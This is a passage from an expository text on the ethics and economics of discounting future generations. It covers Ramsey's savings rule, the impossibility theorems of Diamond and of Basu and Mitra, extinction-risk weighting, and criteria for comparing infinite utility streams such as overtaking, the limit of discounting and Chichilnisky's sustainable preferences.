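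Ramsey illustrated the rule with a family that earns £500 a year. If Bliss is 8 units of enjoyment and spending £200 gives 3, the shortfall is 5. At that level of spending, an extra pound adds about 1/60 of a unit. The family should therefore save the remaining £300, because 300/60 equals the shortfall of 5. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Arrow calculated that, under plausible assumptions, equal weights would require people to save over two thirds of their income.

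Greaves notes that this objection is stronger than the familiar complaint that utilitarianism requires the rich to give too much to the poor, because here the beneficiaries will probably be richer than the people making the sacrifice.

The required saving depends on η as well as δ. Suppose a community's only income is a constant 4 per cent return on its capital. By the Ramsey rule, its consumption should grow at (4 − δ)/η per cent. Capital has to grow at the same rate, so the community saves a share (4 − δ)/(4η) of its income. Ramsey derived an equivalent formula in 1928.

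| η | Share saved with δ = 0 | Share saved with δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 38% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 19% |

A critic who finds 67 per cent excessive can raise δ or η, and several economists, including Partha Dasgupta, choose η. The sacrifice seems unreasonable because later people will be richer, which ηg takes into account, so raising η fits the complaint better. If climate change made later people poorer instead, with consumption falling by 1 per cent a year, then with η = 2 and no impatience the discount rate for goods would be −2 per cent, and saving for the future would become more urgent. A positive δ reduces the weight on future people whether they are rich or poor. *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change* similarly concludes that over such long periods discount rates in general are at best a poor proxy for the ethical considerations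 they are supposed to represent.

### Contradictions without a last date

Chichilnisky and colleagues report that Arrow called the argument from sacrifice the weak one. His strong argument was that refusing to discount future generations is logically inconsistent. It rests on two conditions that look undemanding:

- Equal treatment, or anonymity. Swapping the welfare levels of any two generations leaves a stream equally good.
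- Strong Pareto. If a change makes some generation better off and none worse off, the new stream is better.

Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete and continuous ranking of infinite streams can both treat generations equally and prefer any stream that is better for some generation and worse for none. The proof is short if two streams count as close when they are close in each period taken separately. Let eₙ be the stream in which generation n has welfare 1 and every other generation has 0. Equal treatment makes e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on equally good. As n grows, eₙ approaches the stream of zeros, because the single 1 eventually moves past any given period. Continuity then makes the stream of zeros as good as e₁, although e₁ is better for one generation and worse for none. The conflict persists under the less demanding form of continuity that Koopmans used.

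In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity and proved that no numerical function U can represent a ranking that satisfies the two conditions. The proof needs only welfare levels of 0 and 1. They list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and assign the first to generation 1, the second to generation 2, and so on. For any number p between 0 and 1, let x(p) be the stream in which a generation has welfare 1 if its fraction is below p, and 0 otherwise. Let x⁺(p) be the same stream with one more generation raised from 0 to 1. Because x⁺(p) is better than x(p), U(x⁺(p)) must be greater than U(x(p)), which leaves a gap between them on the number line.

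For any larger number q, x(q) gives 1 to the infinitely many generations with fractions between p and q, while x(p) gives them 0. If the extra generation in x⁺(p) has welfare 0 in x(q), we can swap its welfare in x(q) with that of one of these generations. The swap doesn't change the value of x(q), which is now better than x⁺(p) for some generations and worse for none. So x(q) ranks above x⁺(p), and the gap for q lies entirely above the gap for p. Since the gaps don't overlap and each contains a fraction, every number between 0 and 1 would need a different fraction. This is impossible, because we can list the fractions but not all the numbers between 0 and 1.

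Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking can satisfy both equal treatment and strong Pareto. William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that nobody can write such a ranking down, because any proof that it exists has to use the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain sets exist without giving a way to construct them.

*On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) reviews attempts to find numerical functions by weakening the Pareto condition. No function exists even if the score only has to rise when infinitely many generations gain. One can exist if the score only has to rise when every generation gains. For example, when welfare takes whole-number values from 0 upwards, one can score a stream by the welfare of its worst-off generation. But this score stays the same if every generation except the worst-off gains. *A Social Welfare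 Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) continues the search with a condition near the weaker end of this range.

### How much impatience the theorems support

These theorems show that treating earlier and later welfare equally requires giving something else up, but not that later welfare matters less. They also give almost no support to the discount rates that governments use.

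Many rankings remain once someone gives up equal treatment. A weighted sum of bounded welfare levels satisfies strong Pareto and both forms of continuity if all its weights are positive and have a finite total. The weights could be equal for the first million years and only then begin to fall, or they could even be highest for the five-hundredth generation. Dasgupta points out that, with a constant rate, an arbitrarily small positive δ is enough if technical reasons do require one. Greaves suggests 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent a year, which would change no practical decision.

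One can also reject continuity, as Svensson does. *Future-blindness and the product topology* (2026) stresses that each definition of closeness implies a particular kind of discounting. The paper studies people who disregard everything beyond some date, perhaps because thinking about it takes too much effort. Ramsey would dispute the premise that distant changes are small as readily as the conclusion.

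Chichilnisky and colleagues also give reasons to believe that Koopmans and Diamond meant their results for one consumer planning her own life, not for someone setting policy for society. Koopmans's postulates may describe such a consumer well, and if they do, they imply that she is impatient. But a government need not treat different generations as stages in one person's life.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) explains why knowing that humanity will die out one day isn't quite enough to avoid infinities. They return unless one is absolutely certain that the future is finite, and sometimes even then. If humanity survives to year t with probability 1/(1+t), as in Sozou's case of an uncertain hazard, it is certain to end, but its expected duration is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

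A higher risk of extinction does solve the problem. Chichilnisky and colleagues assume that the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and that each person's welfare is bounded above and below. Expected total welfare is then finite without any pure time preference. They weight each generation by its probability of existing, as the Stern review also does. The review's 0.1 per cent annual rate is therefore a risk of extinction, not a degree of impatience. If that risk is constant, the expected future lasts about 1,000 years. On this reading, γ describes a fact about the world, so it stays fixed only if the risk does.

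The rule can also fail to discount. If population grew by 0.2 per cent a year forever while the risk of extinction was 0.1 per cent a year, expected population would rise without limit and the totals would again be infinite.

### Two alternating streams

Someone who wants equal treatment can also give up the requirement that every pair of streams be comparable. A standard test is the pair

u = (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and v = (0, 1, 0, 1, …).

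The undiscounted totals of u and v are both infinite. The partial sums (the totals up to each date) are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, ... for u and 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, ... for v, so the difference between them alternates between 1 and 0.

The overtaking criterion, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1965, is the test that Bowling and colleagues later applied to policies: one stream is at least as good as another if from some date onwards its partial sum is never lower. By this test u is better than v. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, use discounting instead, but let γ approach 1. The discounted difference between the streams is

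1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + … = 1/(1+γ),

which is 0.526 at γ = 0.9 and 0.503 at γ = 0.99, and tends to 1/2. So u is again better, and the limit also measures by how much.

This measure makes more streams comparable. Suppose the first generation in v receives an extra 0.3. The difference in partial sums now alternates between 0.7 and −0.3, so overtaking cannot rank the streams, but the limit of discounting still ranks u higher, by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. It also treats pure delay more consistently. The streams (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …) and (0, 1/2, 1/4, …) both add up to 1, and the limit of discounting ranks them equally, whereas overtaking ranks the first higher because its partial sum is always slightly larger.

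Several economists have objected that any preference for u over v is a hidden form of impatience, and that the two streams should count as equal. But counting them as equal violates either stationarity or strong Pareto. The stream v is u with a 0 in front. If u and v are equally good, stationarity makes them equally good after a 0 is added to the front of each, so v is as good as (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …). Then u is also as good as that stream, which differs from u only in giving the first generation 0 instead of 1. Strong Pareto requires u to be better.

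Jonsson and Voorneveld explain the advantage of u over v without appealing to impatience. When a stream is delayed by one generation, a newcomer has to fill the empty place at the front. They assume that the delay makes no difference if the newcomer's welfare equals the average of the whole stream, which is 1/2 here. In v the newcomer has 0, so the loss is 1/2.

The limit of discounting satisfies equal treatment, strong Pareto and stationarity, but it cannot rank every pair of streams. Suppose one stream is better than another by 1 at the first date, worse by 2 at date 10, better by 2 at date 100, worse by 2 at date 1,000, and so on. As γ rises towards 1, the discounted difference keeps changing sign, so neither stream counts as at least as good as the other. Such cases may not matter much in practice. The forum post *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics* reports a proof by Jonsson that the criterion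 can compare the streams that arise in Markov decision processes with finitely many choices. For policies that always take the same action in the same state, this follows from the argument behind Blackwell's theorem. A policy whose actions depend on the date could still produce the stream in the example.

*Evaluating the Infinite* proposes keeping the undiscounted sum and enlarging the number system. Hyperreal numbers include infinite quantities that one can add and compare, so an endless stream of 1s has an infinite sum, and raising one generation's welfare makes it larger. In the usual construction, however, the difference between u and v is either 1 or 0, depending on whether an infinite position in the list counts as odd or even. That choice is arbitrary, and nobody can write it out in full. It also affects stationarity, because placing a 0 in front of both streams moves every term by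 one position, which changes a difference of 1 to 0 and a difference of 0 to 1.

| Criterion | Verdict on u and v | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed γ | u better by 1/(1+γ) | equal treatment |
| Overtaking | u better | completeness |
| Limit of discounting | u better by 1/2 | completeness |
| Long-run average | equal | strong Pareto |
| Hyperreal sum | u better or equal, by an arbitrary choice | explicit construction, stationarity |

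The second row loses numerical representation as well as completeness. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) shows that no numerical function can preserve the overtaking criterion, whatever definition of closeness one uses. The average keeps a numerical score because it ignores any finite set of improvements. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) derives the average criterion from axioms about adding streams and consistency between time horizons, at first only for streams that have a well-defined average.

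### Giving weight to the distant future

Fixed discounting has the opposite fault to the average, because it makes the present what Graciela Chichilnisky calls a dictator. A ranking does this if, whenever one stream is better than another, there is a date such that changes to either stream beyond that date cannot reverse the preference. With welfare between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99 per year, no change from year 917 onwards can reverse a lead of 0.01 in discounted value, because those years have a total weight below 0.01.

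A fixed discount factor γ below 1 cannot express a concern only for what eventually happens. Suppose someone would accept any finite number of bad years for the sake of a world that is good for ever afterwards. She prefers n bad years followed by good years for ever to n good years followed by bad years for ever, however large n is. Whatever fixed values good and bad years are given, as long as good years are worth more, a discounted sum gives the same ranking only if γⁿ is above one half. With γ = 0.99 this fails from n = 69, and with any γ below 1 it fails once n is large enough.

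In *Sustainable Development* (2013), Chichilnisky looks for a measure of value that does not underestimate the interests of the future. She proposes "sustainable preferences", under which neither the present nor the distant future is a dictator. One example is a discounted sum, which responds to near events, plus a long-run average, which responds to the distant future.

Such a score violates stationarity, as the earlier example of a single payment and a steady income showed, and it can leave a planner without a best plan. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a society can pay a cost of 3 once, at a date of its choice, to receive 1 in every later period. If it pays at date T, counting from 0, the discounted part is −3 × 0.5ᵀ + 0.5ᵀ = −2 × 0.5ᵀ and the average is 1. The score is −1 for paying at once, 0 for waiting one period, 0.5 for waiting two, and it approaches 1 as the delay grows. Delaying by one more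 period always raises the score, but never paying scores 0, so no plan is best. A society that recalculates in each period will put off the payment forever.
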